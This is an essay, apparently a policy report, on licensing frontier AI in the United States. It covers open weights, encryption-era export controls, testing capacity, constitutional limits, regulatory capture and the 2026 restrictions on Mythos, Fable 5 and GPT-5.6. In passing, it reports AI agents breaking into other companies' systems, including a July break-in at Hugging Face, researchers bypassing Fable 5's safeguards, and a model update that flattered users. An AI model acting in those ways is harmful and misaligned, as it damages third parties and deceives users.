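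If the allegations are true, the scheme was large enough to matter for frontier training. At $50,000 per H100, including its share of servers and networking, $2.5 billion buys 50,000 chips, well above the 29,000 needed to reach 10^26 FLOP in 100 days. The replicas also show that counting servers is a poor way to inspect them. An inspector who had the servers run a calculation would have discovered the fraud.

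Chip controls have delayed Chinese developers without stopping them. After four years of controls, their best open models were still only a few months behind, though nobody knows how close they would have come without the controls. China also makes its own AI chips, which Washington has less control over.

### Whether China might hold back its own models

China could also restrict its own models. The House Homeland Security Committee says Beijing has reportedly considered limiting overseas access to the most advanced ones. But China's State Council has called for an open-source AI ecosystem with "international influence", which would be hard to build without publishing good models.

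If Beijing restricted access but exempted open-weight releases, Chinese developers could keep publishing their models, so the restriction would do little to stop the leak that most concerns an American regulator. If Beijing also held back the weights of the most capable Chinese models, an American licence could keep an ability exclusive for longer, but companies such as Airbnb would have to do without newer versions of those models. Beijing will make that choice, so Washington can't plan on either outcome.

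### Whether to license open weights

The case for licensing open weights is that publication can't be undone, even if the model turns out to be dangerous. The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* quotes the critic Papadatos as saying the industry "shouldn’t open-source dangerous capabilities". He points out that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week but a hospital cannot.

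AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025) accepts that open models are easier to misuse and may be impossible to withdraw. It argues that harm can also be prevented outside the model, for example by banks blocking fraudulent payments and laboratories refusing to synthesise dangerous DNA. If the best models are available only through a few companies' services, everyone else has to rent them and cannot inspect or adapt them, which the essay calls "digital feudalism". With an open model, a hospital can keep patients' records on its own computers, and outside researchers can look for hidden faults.

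The essay supports restrictions only where strong evidence shows an unacceptable risk that less burdensome measures can't reduce. Otherwise, it allows for mandatory outside testing before release, with the results shared with bodies such as CAISI. The developer would have to document its decision about release but wouldn't need permission.

One of the essay's premises, in August 2025, was that even the best models gave bad actors only negligible advantages. That premise has weakened, because by October 2026 an open model could produce working browser attacks for $1,000. But open models have also helped defenders. The Next Web reports that Hugging Face, which hosts open models, used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during the July break-in by OpenAI's agents.

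Developers often keep their strongest models closed even when no law requires it. To explain why, Qiu, Laufer and colleagues use a game between a developer and a specialist firm that improves the developer's model in *A Formal Model of the Economic Impacts of AI Openness Regulation* (2025). Opening the model improves the developer's reputation and lets the specialist do more with it, but the developer loses income from selling access.

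Suppose that, in their formulas, reputation is worth 80 percent of the improved model's performance, the developer's share of sales is 60 percent, and running the model costs 10 percent. With a starting performance of 0.2, the developer gets 0.32 from opening the model fully and 0.10 from keeping it almost closed. With a starting performance of 1, it gets 0.16 from opening it and 0.50 from keeping it closed. A licence fee of 0.3 for open release would therefore make it more profitable to keep the weaker model almost closed, but the developer would keep the stronger one closed anyway. State support can have the opposite effect, and the House committee says that Chinese developers receive a lot of it.

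The value of refusing a licence depends on what people can already download. If an American developer wants to publish a model no more dangerous than the best Chinese open one, refusal does little for safety. If its model would be the first open one able to do something dangerous, refusal could delay that danger by several months. A regulator could therefore compare each model with those already available and require a licence only for releases that would add a serious new danger. It would need to test for particular dangers, since a model with an ordinary overall score might still be the first to help with a biological weapon.

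### The encryption controls of the 1990s

The United States has tried to control the spread of software before. In the early 1990s it treated strong encryption, which scrambles messages so that only the intended reader can understand them, as a munition that needed an export licence. Companies could generally export only weakened versions, typically with a 40-bit key. Such a key has about a trillion possible values, few enough for computers to try them all. In 1995 the French researcher Damien Doligez did this in eight days, using spare time on about 120 workstations and a few larger computers.

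Strong encryption spread anyway. Phil Zimmermann released his program PGP in 1991, and copies soon reached other countries. Investigators spent three years looking into him but never charged him. His supporters later exported the program as printed books, which volunteers abroad scanned back into computers. Foreign companies could sell strong encryption, while American companies offered foreign customers weaker versions. The US government allowed longer keys in the late 1990s and dropped most of the restrictions in January 2000. The weakened versions did harm for much longer. In 2015, researchers found that attackers could still trick many websites and browsers into using them.

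Opponents of AI licensing can fairly cite this history when they discuss published weights, which are as easy to copy as PGP was, but it is a much weaker guide to training. One skilled programmer could write a strong encryption program from published mathematics and run it on a home computer. Training a new frontier model takes billions of dollars and tens of thousands of chips, so a government has far fewer people to watch and some control over what they need. Foreigners also knew how to make strong encryption when the controls applied, whereas only one company may have a new AI ability for several months.

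Encryption mainly protects the people who use it, and the government mainly lost the ability to read their messages. But an AI model that can plan an attack may harm people who never use it, so a delay of a few months could be worth more than it was for encryption.

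## What a licensing authority needs: tests, legal powers and protection from capture

To refuse a licence to a dangerous model, a regulator has to know what counts as the model, what standard it must meet and how to test it. The regulator must then decide before the model is out of date, and be able to withdraw the licence if the decision was wrong. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does all of this for medicines. Carpenter and Ezell conclude that copying the FDA's approach unchanged would suit frontier AI poorly, but that better testing methods and experience with regulating other AI could solve some of the problems.

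### Defining the product

A drug company applies to sell a particular substance at set doses for a named disease. An AI product is much less fixed, because its developer can change the weights, the hidden instructions that accompany each conversation, the filters that block some requests, or the tools the model can use. A model that is harmless in a chat window may be able to attack computers once somebody connects it to the right software. A licence that covers only the weights would miss that change, but a licence for the whole service could require the authority to make a new decision every few days.

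Carpenter and Ezell add that several organisations may share the work. For example, one company might train a model, another retrain it on medical records, and a third build it into an app for doctors. Smith (2024), in *Licensing Frontier AI Development*, suggests that each stage could have its own licence. In his example, Microsoft would need one for its data centres, and OpenAI would need one to train a model there and another to release it. A law would still have to say whether the company that retrains the model needs a licence.

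Guha and colleagues point out that updates are a bigger problem for licensing than for disclosure or registration, because an updated model may be illegal until the regulator approves it. The FDA has begun to let makers of medical AI describe some future changes in their first application, so that one approval covers them all. An AI authority could do the same, perhaps letting developers fix bugs and tighten filters freely but requiring fresh approval to add powerful tools. But the FDA's version doesn't cover using a device on a new group of patients, and new groups of people start using general-purpose models all the time.

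### Setting a standard

Tests before sale work best when they resemble how people will use the product, as when car crash tests imitate common accidents. Guha and colleagues note that nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model in advance, so the authority would have to choose particular dangers to test for.

A test should also have a baseline, so that it measures what people can do with a model that they couldn't do without it. In 2023, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology warned that chatbots could help students to create a pandemic, but Guha and colleagues found that Wikipedia offered much the same pointers. Although models have become far more capable since then, tests should still make this comparison.

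Drug trials can measure many risks. If a drug harms one patient in 1,000, a trial with 3,000 patients has a 95 percent chance of including at least one case. Suppose a model gives dangerous instructions once in every million conversations. A test of 3,000 ordinary conversations has only a 0.3 percent chance of catching this, but a model that has 100 million conversations a day would give such instructions about 100 times a day. Testers can search for the fault deliberately, but then they can't tell how often real users would encounter it, and attackers will be searching too.

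For some harms, nobody can estimate a reliable probability. Economists call this Knightian uncertainty, and Carpenter and Ezell list it among the reasons drug-style approval fits AI badly. Another reason they list is that AI's risks can spread beyond its users. Most of a drug's benefits and side effects fall on the same patient, so the FDA can weigh one against the other. A model may benefit its users while harming other people, so good results for users aren't enough to justify approving it.

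Legislators sometimes require tests before anybody has agreed on what to measure. New York City twice postponed enforcing a law on bias audits for hiring software because of the many comments and questions about the audits, even though the law covered only one use of AI. Khan's critique of OpenAI's proposed federal law, for the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), found that the proposal's most important requirements relied on methods that did not yet exist. Even *Certified Safe* (2024), which favours approval regulation, recommends that governments do groundwork before applying it to frontier models.

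Some of this work has started. *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform* (Kelley, 2026) describes a service from the government's standards institute that grades models in selected areas with exclusive test data. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026) reports on DualChem, a test from Scale AI that is meant to help agencies judge risks in chemistry. Meta, which would probably need a licence itself, bought 49 percent of Scale in 2025. Outsiders can check a published standard for developers' influence, but the White House had not published the voluntary testing framework it finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

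### Testing on ten million dollars a year

CAISI is the obvious American candidate for a licensing authority. The government recently renamed it the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026).

If each employee costs $250,000 a year with overheads, that budget pays for 40 people and leaves nothing for computing. It comes to about $147,000 for each of the 68 American models in the 2025 sample. If each model spent 30 days in testing, the 40 employees would have five or six to test at any time. About seven people could work on each, but that would leave nobody to write standards, inspect data centres or defend decisions in court. A high threshold would reduce the number of models to test, though each would probably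 need more thorough testing than CAISI does now.

The agency also lacks stable leadership. In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISI's parent institute has been acting director since. CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on AI systems, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

Your AI Reference (2026), a minor news site, reports that the June House draft would authorise $100 million a year for CAISI for three years. Congress would still have to provide the money in a separate budget law. Even with funding, building expertise would take time. Smith notes that most people who understand machine learning work in companies and universities, and that an authority could begin with contractors but would eventually need its own staff. Jake Taylor, who established CAISI, thinks the capacity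 to check AI systems is falling further behind what the systems can do. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* (2026), he calls for public, standardised testing tools, which would also let outside researchers share the work.

### Deciding in time

The FDA's median review took 2.8 years for applications between 1986 and 1992. By 2018 the median for standard applications was 10.1 months, although Guha and colleagues cite research suggesting that the FDA saved some of this time by accepting weaker evidence. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro in April 2026. A 10.1-month review starting then would have ended in February 2027, about three months after GPT-6.2 Astra came out.

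A licensing authority that can't keep up with applications soon causes long delays. If it can review 40 models a year and receives 68 applications a year, it has 28 left over after the first year, and a new applicant waits more than eight months for its review to begin. After two years the wait is nearly 17 months. Agencies can expand. The FDA approved 64 medical devices with AI in 2018 and 221 in 2023, but those devices do much narrower jobs than a frontier model.

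The law has to specify what happens if the authority misses its deadline. An underfunded authority ends up approving nearly everything if developers may then go ahead, and banning nearly everything if they must wait. A compromise would allow one short extension, which the authority could use only if it identified a specific danger in writing. Smith thinks speed may be the most important quality an AI regulator can have.

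### Withdrawing permission

Regulators often find it harder to withdraw a product than to approve it. In 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug to prevent premature births. A larger trial in 2019 found no benefit, but the manufacturer fought to keep the drug on sale, and the FDA did not withdraw approval until April 2023.

American law normally requires an agency to give a licence holder written notice and a chance to correct the problem before revoking a licence. The agency can skip this step if the violation was wilful or if public safety requires it. An AI law should probably spell out its own emergency power, because companies will dispute whether public safety requires skipping the step.

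A developer can switch off a model on its own servers within minutes, which is much faster than recalling a drug. But hospitals and businesses that depend on the model would lose it just as quickly, and a regulator might hesitate to cause that much disruption. A licence could require each developer to keep an older, approved version ready as a replacement. OpenAI went back to an earlier version of GPT-4o when it withdrew an update that had made the model flatter users. Once a model's weights are public, the developer can no longer switch it off or replace it everywhere, because other people can run their own copies.

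### Whether publishing a model is speech

The First Amendment to the US Constitution protects free speech, and courts are especially suspicious of rules that require permission to speak. The closest precedents come from the encryption controls of the 1990s. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein needed a licence to publish the source code of an encryption program. In 1999 a federal appeals court held that his code was protected expression and that the licensing rules were unconstitutional. The court later withdrew that ruling to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before the court decided again.

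In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code. A third agreed in *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), but upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs because the order targeted what the program did rather than any idea it expressed.

A model's weights have a weaker claim to protection as speech than source code does. Programmers write and read code, whereas weights are billions of numbers that training produces and that mean nothing to a reader. But researchers publish weights so that others can check and extend their work, and a model's output is largely words. In May 2025, in a lawsuit against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to hold at that early stage that a chatbot's output was speech. The question is unsettled, so a licence requirement for open weights would end up in court.

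If publishing weights does count as speech, *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965) suggests which safeguards a licensing law would need. Maryland required cinemas to get a censor's approval before showing a film. The Supreme Court ruled that the censor had to decide quickly, had to go to court itself to stop a film, and could hold the film back only briefly while a judge decided.

A licence to train is safer from this challenge, because running tens of thousands of chips looks more like industrial activity than expression. Legislators can reduce the risk further by basing refusals on measured dangers, such as a model's ability to help build a weapon, and never on the opinions it expresses. They could also exempt research papers, even those that describe a model's training.

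### How much Congress must decide itself

An agency has only the powers that Congress gives it, and the Supreme Court has become stricter about enforcing that limit. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), it held that an agency needs clear permission from Congress to make decisions of great economic and political importance. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), it told judges to decide for themselves what an unclear law means, instead of accepting an agency's reasonable reading as they had before. An agency that tried to build an AI licensing system out of an old law on exports or defence production would therefore probably lose in court.

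Congress can still leave some decisions to experts. Under *Loper Bright*, a law may expressly let an agency define a term. In 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a telephone subsidy scheme because Congress had given the agency enough guidance on how to run it. A licensing law would be more likely to survive a legal challenge if it explicitly required developers to have a licence, listed the harms it was meant to prevent, set the first thresholds, and specified how far, and for what reasons, the agency could change them.

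### Treating applicants alike

An excluded company could also argue that the law denies it equal protection by favouring its competitors, but this argument usually fails. For ordinary business regulation, courts ask only whether the rule is rationally connected to a legitimate purpose, and preventing a catastrophe is one. In *Williamson v. Lee Optical* (1955), the Supreme Court upheld restrictions on opticians even though it thought they might be needless and wasteful.

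The risk is greater if a law seems only to protect established firms, and appeals courts disagree about whether that is allowed. In 2013 one sided with Louisiana monks who wanted to sell wooden caskets, which state law allowed only funeral directors to do. Another had upheld a similar Oklahoma law in 2004.

A law that reserved frontier AI for three named companies, or allowed only three licences without a safety reason for that number, would therefore be easier to challenge in court than one that licensed every company that met published conditions. Congress could strengthen the second kind of law by collecting evidence for each condition.

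### Stigler's theory of capture

A lawful and well-funded authority may still come to serve the companies it licenses. The economist George Stigler argued in *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) that this is the usual outcome. In his view, industries seek regulation because it benefits them, and politicians provide it in return for votes and money. An industry might want subsidies, fixed prices or limits on substitute products, but Stigler paid particular attention to barriers against new competitors. He noted that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed American airlines, had not admitted any new major airline since its creation in 1938.

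The theory depends on how much each party has at stake. Suppose a licensing rule makes AI $1 a year more expensive for each of 100 million customers, and five companies split the extra $100 million equally. Few customers will fight over $1, but each company has $20 million a year to defend. Five companies can also agree on a lobbying position much more easily than 100 million customers can. Having only a few developers therefore makes the authority easier to capture, even though it also makes inspection easier.

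A regulator can be captured without bribery. It may rely on the companies to explain the technology, hear from their staff every week and almost never hear from a start-up that gave up. Some officials will also hope to work for the companies later.

Licensing can have benefits despite capture. Guha and colleagues cite research that links political spending by doctors' groups to more occupational licensing in health care, but also studies in which quality improved after states began to license health workers. An AI licence could likewise both make models safer and protect established companies.

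### How a company can gain from a costly rule

In 1983 the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman described how a company can profit from raising its rivals' costs, even if its own costs rise as well. Suppose a licence costs every developer $40 million a year in tests, lawyers and security:

| | Large company | New entrant |
|---|---|---|
| Annual revenue | $20 billion | $50 million |
| Cost of the licence | $40 million | $40 million |
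| Share of revenue | 0.2% | 80% |

The entrant probably gives up. If its competition would have reduced the large company's profit by $300 million a year, the licence leaves the large company $260 million better off, even if it does nothing for safety.

However, an entrant that small couldn't afford to train a frontier model. An entrant that spends $2 billion a year would pay only 2 percent of its budget for the same licence, and delay would hurt it more than the fee. In a six-month wait it would spend $1 billion with nothing to sell, while the large company took in $10 billion from models that already had approval. Lower fees for small companies wouldn't help this entrant much, but faster decisions would.

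Medicine shows how high such barriers can become. Guha and colleagues cite a median cost of $1.14 billion to bring a new drug or biological treatment to market, although most of that pays for research companies would need to do anyway. They also cite a study that found the only meaningful competition in new high-risk medical devices came from established companies.

### What AI companies have asked for

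The record of AI companies since 2023 fits poorly with the idea that they wanted a licence mainly to keep rivals out. Companies with that aim would be expected to keep pressing for a licence with low thresholds and high fixed costs. Altman aimed his 2023 proposal at the leading developers, and by 2025 he had turned against prior approval. OpenAI's 2026 proposal gave CAISI no power to block a model.

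Anthropic has asked for stricter rules, at least in public. In 2025 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, criticised a proposed ten-year ban on state AI laws as "too blunt" and asked Congress to require disclosure of testing methods, according to Biometric Update. In June 2026 the company called for compulsory independent tests and a government power to block or delay dangerous models. Quartz (2026) reports that the plan would cover only companies that had trained a model with more than 10^25 FLOP and either earned more than $500 million from AI or spent more than $1 billion on AI research. Anthropic would therefore bear compliance costs that most start-ups would avoid, the reverse of raising rivals' costs. The company also told Congress not to override state laws without a "rigorous" federal one, according to The American Bazaar (2026).

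### Anthropic's draft bill

On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The bill would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*, adds that only the Commerce Department could seek to suspend a model, and that it would need a federal court order.

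Safety advocates compared the draft unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, the main bill already before Congress. *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* (Hashim, 2026) criticises the draft mainly for letting outside evaluators certify themselves and for making it very hard to block a model. The court would have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public, but would not be required to consider the harm from leaving the model available. Commerce could never set standards for evaluators or for what makes a model safe. The draft would also override the main state laws on frontier AI, so only Congress could strengthen the rules later. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expected evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least demanding audits.

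Hashim found some parts of the draft better than the FRONTIER Act, including its provisions on company security and on AI that automates AI research. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it. He said the draft put the June proposals into legal language and left out some things the company eventually wants in law (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*).

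The requirement for a court order resembles what the Supreme Court demanded of Maryland's film censors, and it would protect a company from a government that wanted to punish it for political reasons. Hashim thinks the draft reflects Anthropic's experience as the target of a "capricious executive branch". But a court case could take weeks while the public used the model. A temporary emergency order from the agency, followed by a quick court ruling, would guard against political abuse without leaving a dangerous model on sale.

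The draft supports Stigler's claim that industries shape regulation to suit themselves, but it is poor evidence that Anthropic wants to exclude competitors, because light audits and a weak power to block would also help new developers. On this record, capture in AI is more likely to produce a regulator that can't stop the leading companies than one that shuts out their rivals. Licensing would change the companies' incentives, though, because licence holders would benefit from keeping rivals out.

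### Companies that fear the risk themselves

A company can ask for rules because it sincerely fears what it is building. As in the race model, a cautious company can lose its lead. A rule that binds everybody removes that disadvantage, so it makes sense for a worried developer to ask for one and to resist slowing down alone.

Sincere and selfish motives can also support the same law. The economist Bruce Yandle called this "bootleggers and Baptists" in 1983, after American laws against selling alcohol on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws on moral grounds, and bootleggers liked them because legal bars had to close. Both kinds of supporter may work at the same AI company, as safety researchers who fear a catastrophe and lobbyists who want manageable rules.

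Outsiders can check which companies a proposal would burden, even though they can't see the motives behind it. A company that accepts strict duties for itself and exempts smaller rivals is probably not trying to keep those rivals out. OpenAI has asked politicians to give CAISI more money and support, according to ABC News. That is some evidence of sincerity, since a stronger CAISI could find more faults in OpenAI's models, but the evidence is weaker while CAISI can't block a release. Semafor reported that in September 2026 OpenAI's global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, urged Congress to prefer "meaningful action over policy perfection", but "meaningful action" could describe almost any of the bills in circulation.

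A sincere company can still propose a bad rule, because its staff see the problem from inside the company. Legislators can judge the proposed rule by what it would do if a less careful company or a less honest government were in charge, without having to settle whether Altman or Amodei means what he says.

### Safeguards against capture

One safeguard is to separate the people who write the standard from those who apply it. Under the executive order of June 2026, the director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard for which models need government assessment and decides which models meet it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) proposes adding independent assessors from federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory. The centres' agreements with the government restrict outside work, so they don't depend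 on AI developers for money. Federal agencies would still make the final decision.

How assessors are chosen and paid affects what they report, as an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat showed. Factories had chosen and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported illegal emissions as legal. Esther Duflo and colleagues (2013) arranged for some factories to get randomly assigned auditors, who were paid from a central fund and whose readings other inspectors sometimes checked. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a factory's emissions as legal, and the factories cut their pollution. An AI authority could assign testers the same way. Random assignment is harder when only a few groups can test a frontier model, but paying them from a common fund would still remove one reason to please the developer.

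An authority also needs protection from politicians. CAISI's officials have recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to ABC News. Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) describes a plan to move three senior CAISI officials there. Supporters say the change could bring CAISI more attention and money, but critics fear that the White House could alter or suppress its findings. If a licensing authority were placed under similar control, it could delay the products of a company the president disliked. Fixed terms for the authority's leaders would help, but less than they once would have, because the Supreme Court has made it easier for presidents to dismiss the heads of agencies. A duty to publish test results and the reasons for every decision, except details that would help an attacker, would be harder to get around.

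Other safeguards would keep the market open. The law could set fees in proportion to revenue, bar senior officials from joining a licensed company for several years, and pay for experts to represent start-ups and the public in the authority's proceedings. Above all, it could guarantee a licence to every applicant that meets the conditions, so that established companies can't argue that the market already has enough developers.

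Congress could also make the law expire after, say, five years unless it votes to renew it. The companies that gained from the law would then have to defend it in public, with evidence of what it had prevented. Congress created the Civil Aeronautics Board in 1938 without such a deadline, and didn't open the airline market to new competitors until 1978.

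## How the United States controlled model releases in 2026

In 2026 the US government decided when the public could use several frontier models, although Congress had passed no licensing law. The government issued one binding order and otherwise made requests, which companies accepted. Officials had no published standard to apply, and developers had no regular way to appeal. This amounted to a form of approval before release, without most of the safeguards that a statute could have provided.

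### Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos

Anthropic set the first limit itself. In April it announced a restricted release of its new model, Mythos Preview, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws, according to Michigan Public's *Trump signs AI safety order seeking voluntary review of new models* (2026). Through Project Glasswing, it offered the model to selected partners who worked on cybersecurity. OpenAI formed a similar group, Daybreak, for its own cybersecurity model. Quartz (2026) reports that both companies decided for themselves whom to admit and often chose large business customers.

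At that point the government wanted more access to Mythos. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went to the White House on 17 April to discuss it, according to Bloomberg Law's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). Relations were already poor because in March the Pentagon had designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label it usually reserves for foreign adversaries. Other developers were cooperating, and on 5 May the Commerce Department announced agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. People at leading AI companies said they wanted to avoid "more draconian steps", according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026).

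### Executive Order 14409

Mythos also changed opinions inside the White House, where officials argued for weeks about how far to go. An early draft of an executive order proposed 90 days of compulsory testing, but the White House scrapped it in May, according to The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order*. According to an anonymous source in Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026), David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, got the period cut to 30 days and the scheme made voluntary, and Ryan Baasch of the National Economic Council pushed for a clause against licensing.

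Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on 2 June. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer can then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", whom the company and the government choose together. The public could wait longer than 30 days, since the limit covers only the time before the partners get the model.

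Under section 3(c), the clause that Baasch wanted, nobody may read section 3 as authorising a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing. Officials cannot rely on section 3 to create a licence, but they keep whatever powers they have under other laws, which section 5 of the order expressly preserves. The Commerce Department used one of those powers ten days later.

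### The withdrawal of Fable 5

On Friday 12 June, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from the models Fable 5, which was on general sale, and Mythos 5, a restricted counterpart. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* reports that Anthropic may have had as little as 90 minutes to comply. The company couldn't check its customers' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everyone that evening.

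The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got it to do cybersecurity work they should have blocked. Officials had already tried to persuade Anthropic to pause the release. One told Axios that the model had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Anthropic replied that other available models could do the same work and that people defending computer systems did it routinely. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same argument in an open letter.

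Some defenders also lost access to Mythos 5. By 24 June parts of the NSA could no longer use it, as DiMolfetta reported in *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026). Two days later the administration allowed a limited release, which eventually reached about 100 approved organisations.

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, after 19 days. In return, it had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, coordinate with the government on future models, and limit Mythos 5 to approved American organisations. It also added guardrails against misuse of Fable 5's hacking abilities, according to PYMNTS's *White House Signals Hands-On Approach to Oversight of AI Systems*. Quartz still described Fable 5 as restricted later in July, but that was probably out of date.

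### The restricted release of GPT-5.6

OpenAI had planned to open GPT-5.6 to everyone on 26 June. At the government's request, it instead offered what Altman called a "limited preview". Only customers the administration had approved could use the model, according to Broadband Breakfast's *OpenAI and Anthropic Limit New AI Models to Trump-Approved Customers*. OpenAI accepted the arrangement but said it shouldn't become the "long-term default". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given the company a "green light", and the general release came the next day.

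Before the limits on GPT-5.6, the Fable order could have been just another part of the administration's quarrel with Anthropic. Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, took those limits as evidence of a wider policy. The government gave Anthropic an order and OpenAI a request. But OpenAI agreed to wait and Anthropic reportedly didn't, so the difference isn't clear evidence of favouritism.

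### Gold Eagle and the argument over permission

The June order also called for a clearinghouse where government and industry would pool reports of software flaws, rank them and coordinate repairs. It started in July under the name Gold Eagle (Stanciuc 2026, *Gold Eagle*). On 17 July CNBC, citing anonymous sources, reported that Gold Eagle would also decide which organisations got early access to new models. Anthropic would then need approval for its Glasswing partners and OpenAI for its Daybreak partners, according to Constantin (2026) in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*.

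A White House official told CNBC that the administration doesn't approve private companies' releases and that all its dealings with them are voluntary. The official also said, according to Quartz, that the companies alone decide when and how widely to release a model.

Dean Ball, who had proposed regulating AI companies instead of individual models, disagreed. In FAI's *What Should Be Done* (2026), he called the supposedly voluntary programme a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". His main complaint was that nobody knew the requirements. He thought even the administration didn't know what a company would have to do to make officials comfortable with the wide release of a model as capable as Mythos.

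Adam Conner of the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, made a similar case in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. He accepted that no single step amounted to licensing, but argued that together the steps let the president set the standard, choose the early users and time the release. He also saw the treatment of Anthropic as an implicit threat to every other developer. He used the same label in the title of an October article for Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026).

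| Model | What officials did | What the company did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | Sought wider access | Limited the release itself | Selected partners only |
| Fable 5 | Issued an export order | Switched it off for everyone | Back on general sale after 19 days |
| Mythos 5 | Issued the same order | Switched it off for everyone | Limited release after 14 days |
| GPT-5.6 | Asked for a limited release | Agreed | General release after 13 days |

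The official's statement is wrong about Fable 5, because Anthropic could not legally supply the model to foreigners for 19 days. It is literally right about GPT-5.6, which OpenAI could lawfully have launched on 26 June, but OpenAI made its choice two weeks after the government had taken a competitor's main product off the market with almost no notice. The only developer known to have resisted a request got an order soon afterwards. This is only one case, and the report from Amazon may have mattered more than the refusal, but a sensible company would still hesitate to refuse. Ball and Conner therefore described the situation in June better than the White House did. It is harder to establish whether developers still needed permission in practice by the autumn, because the rules were secret by then.

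### A rulebook that few developers have read

The administration finished its voluntary framework by 1 August and discussed it with companies on 4 August, but has not published it. Nolan (2026) describes some of its contents in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, drawing on reports and an anonymous source. The framework seems to apply to closed models that have state-of-the-art abilities and pose a national security risk, but the source said that it defines neither condition clearly. Companies can submit a nearly finished model up to 30 days before release. Several officials, rather than a single agency, review it. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the model stays in high-security storage, with a detailed log of everyone who uses it.

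Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic attended the meeting, along with "a variety of smaller companies", according to *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). But *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) cites a Semafor report that the administration generally left smaller and open-source developers out of the discussions. Both accounts could be true if the administration invited only a few smaller companies, but either way, developers who weren't invited didn't know the rules.

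Open-weight models appear to fall outside the framework. This could help their developers, who can release models without review whenever they like, but it could also hurt them, because customers may prefer a closed model that the government has examined. Nolan found that even companies working with open weights didn't know whether they could submit a model. The framework also leaves out the Chinese open-weight models that most worry the U.S. government.

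On 9 September, 28 organisations, including Public Citizen on the left and Americans for Prosperity on the right, asked Trump to publish the framework (ARI, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). They accepted that some details might need to stay secret, but argued that showing the rules only to the largest companies put smaller and open-source laboratories at a disadvantage and could lead to regulatory capture.

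### The Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September Trump and the heads of leading AI companies announced the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page agreement that Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators and oversight by independent board members. The companies also promised to work to ensure that their AI doesn't "hack or access technical systems in unintended ways" (*Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, The Straits Times, 2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed by then that their models had broken into other companies' systems. Amodei called the accord only "a start".

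In October the administration's AI task force adopted its charter, as Gold (2026) reported in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The task force told developers to report incidents and warned that it would not tolerate "a failure to take responsibility", according to Stan (2026) in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

The accord had no deadlines until 3 December, when the task force met Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceX. The companies agreed to form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December. They are to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review their compliance by then, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*.

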